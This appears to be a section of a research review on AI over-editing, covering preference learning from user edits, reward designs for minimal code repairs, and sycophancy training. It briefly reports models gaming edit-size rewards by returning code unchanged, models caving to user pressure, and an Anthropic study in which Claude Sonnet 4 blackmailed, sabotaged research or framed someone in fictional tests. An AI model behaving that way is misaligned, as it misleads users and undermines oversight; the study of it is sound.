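In the experiments on personal stories and planted bugs, a general preservation instruction reduced the change by only about a third. Such an instruction can also affect whether an edit works. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to repair code in Verilog, a chip-design language, with and without a sentence requesting minimal changes. With the sentence, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 69.5% to 56.0%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 56.7% to 68.0%. Both models also produced many more repairs that passed while changing no more code than the reference repair. These models are old, but the opposite effects on pass rates are a good reason to test an instruction on the model that will receive it.

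More specific notes can help even a leading model. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to repair code precisely and pasted its reasoning about each bug into the prompt for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of Sol's edited lines that were necessary for the repair rose from 61.5% to 66.1%, and the same notes raised Qwen3.8-Max's share by 12.4 points. The researchers think the notes helped because they named the faulty line and included reasoning about whether each edit was worth making. A programmer can write a similar note, such as "the bug is in the file path, and the seven is deliberate," but only after finding the bug.

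### Learning preferences from a user's edits

If a writer keeps changing an assistant's capitals back to lower case, the system can write down the preference itself. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built an early system of this kind, called CIPHER. It doesn't retrain the model. It keeps a list of short descriptions of what the user seems to want, and handles each new task in five steps:

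1. It converts the new material, such as an article to summarize, into a list of numbers representing its content, and finds the most similar material from earlier tasks.
2. It retrieves the preference stored with each match. If there are several, a language model merges them into one description.
3. The model writes a draft with that description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the draft, and the system counts the tokens the user inserted, deleted or replaced.
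5. If the user changed very little, the system stores the description it has just used. Otherwise, it asks the language model what preference would explain the edits, and stores the answer.

The system treats small edits separately. Otherwise, when a user barely changes a draft, a model would infer that the user has no preferences, when the draft may already have satisfied them.

Suppose the assistant drafts a post and the writer changes all the capitals to lower case. The system might store "conversational, all lower case" and use it for the next post. The writer can read and correct that line, so the stored preferences work much like a style sheet that the system drafts.

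Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails. GPT-4 played a user whose hidden preferences depended on the type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and questions and answers for movie reviews. The best versions of CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that learned nothing. In a small check, three people edited drafts to match a stated preference. They made about twice as many changes to CIPHER's drafts as to those of a system that was given the preference from the start.

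The researchers also tried learning a single preference for all documents. This reduced editing for emails, but for summaries it increased editing by 20% to 35% compared with learning nothing. A system that stores a preference for lower case without recording where it applies could be worse than one with no memory. CIPHER's matching by content only partly prevents this. A grant application for a friendship charity might closely resemble the essay on debt, but the writer would probably want capitals in the application.

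Fewer edits also don't prove that a system has understood the user. On summaries, CIPHER's description was closest to the correct preference in only 48% to 57% of rounds, compared with 20% for guessing. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) later found only a weak correlation between the accuracy of the inferred preferences and the amount of editing.

That later work infers preferences from samples of the user's writing. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) warns that making people write summaries from scratch to provide these samples would probably worsen their experience. This is less of a problem when the user wants help with an existing essay, because the essay is already a sample.

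Another weakness of learning from edits is that people don't correct everything they dislike. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), which uses edits to retrain the model, includes simulated "weak" users who act on only some of their preferences each time. Real users may correct even less. In the experiments on political writing, people edited the AI version only 23% of the time. A system that counts every untouched sentence as approved will learn preferences the user doesn't have.

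### Training on planted bugs

Zhu and colleagues measured over-editing on 400 programs with planted bugs, then tested whether training could reduce it. They planted one to ten bugs in each of 4,141 programs and trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in four ways.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from the smallest repair of each program. In a variant called rejection sampling, the model wrote eight repairs, and the researchers trained it on the three smallest that passed the tests. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training, the model learned to prefer the smallest passing repair to the largest.

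In reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 repairs for each program and received a reward for each:

r(M) = 0.1 − excess(M) if the repair M passes

r(M) = −0.2 if it fails

Here excess(M) is the excess edit distance used in the debugging tests, which is the share of tokens the model changed beyond the smallest repair. A working repair with an excess of 0.28 scores −0.18, only slightly more than a failed repair.

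The researchers tested the trained models on the bug types used in training and on 20 new types. They also checked general coding ability with a separate test, on which the original model had scored 32.6%.

| Training | Passed, familiar bugs | Passed, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | General coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
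| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning mostly taught the model to reverse the particular kinds of bug in its training data. The model did very little excess editing on new kinds of bug, but this was measured only on the repairs that passed, which were fewer than half. The model trained with reinforcement learning fixed about as many new bugs as the one trained with DPO, with roughly half the excess editing. Reinforcement learning was also the only method that didn't reduce general coding ability.

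Zhu and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The largest version nearly matched full training, with an excess of 0.051. They conclude that minimal editing is largely a preference the model can learn. The model may therefore not have needed a new skill to edit less, which fits the earlier finding that a ten-word instruction reduces over-editing without training.

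The training also reduced excess editing on real bugs in Java, a language it hadn't covered, from 0.114 to 0.060. But the model fixed only about 7% of those bugs both before and after training, so this is weak evidence.

### Rewards that count necessary edits

Developers often reward coding models only for passing tests, which can make over-editing worse. Ke and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model this way on Verilog. Its pass rate rose from 57.4% to 68.4%, but the share of its first attempts that both passed and changed no more than the reference repair fell from 36.7% to 8.5%.

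Their alternative, PRepair, begins by having a model plant varied bugs in working programs. The model then makes several attempts to repair each program, and each attempt receives the reward

R = 1 − T · β · σ((D − mean) / sd) if it is correct

R = 0 if it is incorrect

D is the number of changed lines divided by the length of the buggy program, and the mean and standard deviation come from the correct attempts at the same program. σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. T applies the penalty only when a large enough share of the attempts are correct, so that it doesn't train the model away from big edits before the model can fix the bug. The main experiments set that share at 80% and the penalty strength β at 0.05. A correct repair of average size then scores 0.975, and one that is a standard deviation larger scores about 0.963.

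With this reward, the share of precise first attempts on Verilog rose from 36.7% to 68.1%, a gain of 31.4 percentage points. A smaller model gained 34.2 points on Python. The 80% condition may matter less than its designers expected, because removing it barely changed the 7B model's results on Python. Raising β to 0.25 lowered both the pass rate and precision.

Edit size is still a crude measure of whether an edit was necessary. Zhan and colleagues compared several repairs of the same bugs and found that smaller edits were only slightly more likely to pass. Their PreciseCoder method checks the edits themselves. For each planted bug, it takes the correct program, replaces the known repair with the model's edit, and reruns the tests. This shows which bugs the model fixed (recall) and how many of its edited lines the repairs needed (precision). The reward is

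r = ⅔ · pass + ⅓ · F₁

where pass is 1 or 0, and F₁ is high only when precision and recall are both high. In this comparison, all the rewards trained the same small Qwen3.5 model:

| Reward | Passed | Edited lines that were needed | Lines edited | Correct programs left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 | 30.6% |
| Tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 | 19.3% |
| PRepair's reward | 53.3% | 58.6% | 3.7 | 43.3% |
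| PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% |

The last column is especially relevant to deliberate departures because it shows what the model does when asked to fix a correct program. Rewarding the model only for passing tests made it more likely to change such a program. PreciseCoder made the model less likely to do so, although no training example contained correct code.

A larger PreciseCoder model's written reasoning suggests why. On correct programs, the model considered more possible bugs than the untrained model did, and it left the code alone more often when it had considered many. It seems to have learned to check whether a possible bug is real before changing the code. The model in the table still changed about half of the correct programs.

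### How each objective can go wrong

A model rewarded for small edits may learn to make none. After such training, the small model in the Rust experiment returned about a fifth of the functions unchanged. Zhu and colleagues' reward could encourage this too. If a model can fix a bug only with a rewrite whose excess is 0.4, it gets −0.3 for the rewrite and −0.2 for returning the broken program. PRepair avoids this problem because a correct repair always gets at least 0.95. The risk is greater in prose because no test fails when the model leaves a typo such as "thier" in an essay.

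A penalty on edit size does little to discourage small but unwanted changes, such as cutting the retry count from seven to three, which changes a single token. PreciseCoder's reward discourages them more, because a model that repairs one line and needlessly changes the line with the retry count has a precision of only 50%. But this depends on having a reference repair that leaves the retry count at seven.

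Training on user satisfaction will teach a model to polish, and may lead it to remove deliberate departures. Raters tend to favor familiar text, and most writers in the experiments on political writing preferred the AI's version even though it changed how readers saw them. Developers could reduce this problem by asking the writer about each change separately, so that liking a smoother second paragraph doesn't count as approval of the capitals.

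Penalizing agreement can teach a model to override sound choices. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, training models to resist pressure often made them ignore evidence as well. The researchers found that many of the same internal components were involved in yielding to pressure and in responding to evidence, which would explain why it is hard to reduce one without the other. Lee cites a similar result for a method that adjusts a model's internal activity to reduce sycophancy. The method also reduced agreement with users who were right.

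### Accepting good corrections and resisting bad ones

Developers can train a model to accept good arguments and resist bad ones at the same time. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models debate trivia questions and explored several possible replies at each turn. A reply scored well if it gave the right answer or led to right answers later in the debate. They then used preference training to favor the higher-scoring replies, with equal numbers of examples of accepting and resisting.

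They tested a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on debates in which the other side was right half the time:

| Training | Right when the other side was wrong | Right when the other side was right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training a model only to resist didn't improve its resistance on this test, perhaps partly because some training runs produced models that refused to answer questions. The model with balanced training did better in both situations. When the researchers replied to its answers with "I don't think so. Are you sure?", its accuracy stayed at about 73%, while the untrained model's fell from 73% to 40%.

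Ma and colleagues had less consistent results when they trained smaller models both to resist pressure and to use evidence. On fact-checking questions, this joint training made one Llama model cave to pressure 26.4 points less often and use evidence slightly more, whereas training only to resist had lowered its use of evidence by about 50 points. But on math problems, joint training made the same model cave 11.1 points more often. Qwen3-8B, which had rarely caved before training, caved more often afterward on three of the four sets of questions. Developers should therefore probably check whether a model caves to pressure before they train it not to.

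Even successful balanced training may not help with deliberate departures. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict about 96% of the time whether their trained 8B model would change its answer, using the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and the alternative. Relying on those probabilities is sensible for trivia questions, but a deliberate departure is improbable by definition. A model that accepts corrections only when they seem plausible might fix "thier" when asked but resist restoring the user's lower case.

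All this training also relies on questions with right answers. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* rewards each step of a model's reasoning according to how much that step reduces uncertainty about the correct answer. Whether the essay should have capitals has no factually right answer, so a developer would have to use the writer's decision as the right answer.

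### Whether the training carries over

Some of this training carries over to new kinds of bugs and a new programming language, though all of the tasks are still code repair. PreciseCoder models were trained only on one-line bugs in single files, but on longer bugs and bugs in larger projects, the share of their edited lines that were needed was 17 to 20 points higher than before training. On Verilog, a PRepair model trained only on Python kept its pass rate stable and made more precise repairs, while the pass rate of one trained only on Python tests fell from 57.1% to 48.8%.

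Anthropic has studied much larger differences between training and use. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional situations in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

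Another dataset, in which users describe their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, worked better still. It lowered the misbehavior rate about as much as a set of near-copies of the test that was 28 times larger, and the resulting model also did best on a separate audit of its behavior. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal: without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's constitution, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

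If the same holds for editing, thousands of before-and-after pairs might teach a model little more than to leave lower case alone. Examples in which an assistant explains why it corrected "thier" but kept the lower case might generalize better to other deliberate choices, such as a private term or an odd constant. None of these studies tested this, and avoiding blackmail is a very different task from judging whether a sentence fragment is deliberate.

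The explanation a model is given can also determine what it learns from an example. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a set of principles before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the principles in the documents. Likewise, depending on the explanation, an example of preserved lower case could teach a model to "never touch unusual text" or to "keep what the writer would stand by," and only the second rule would let it correct a typo like "thier."

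Researchers at the same company remain cautious. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results on ethical advice, where Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious kind of training generalized poorly. So developers can't assume that a model that preserves an odd constant will also preserve an odd thesis.

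### From code to prose

The studies that trained models to make smaller or more necessary edits used only code, where tests can confirm that a repair works and researchers can plant bugs with known repairs. The work on learning from user edits includes prose, but there the user corrects a draft the model wrote. None of these studies trained a model to revise a person's essay while keeping the writer's deliberate departures from the norm.

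A developer could adapt PreciseCoder's reward to train a model to preserve deliberate choices. Writers would first label the oddities in their drafts "leave it" or "fix it." The model would then gain credit for correcting those labeled "fix it" and lose credit for changing anything else. Training on matched pairs would prevent the model from scoring well by always editing or never editing.

The labels would be slow to collect. The reward would also need a separate check for changes of meaning, because an edit can turn "never" into "need not" without changing anything the writer labeled.
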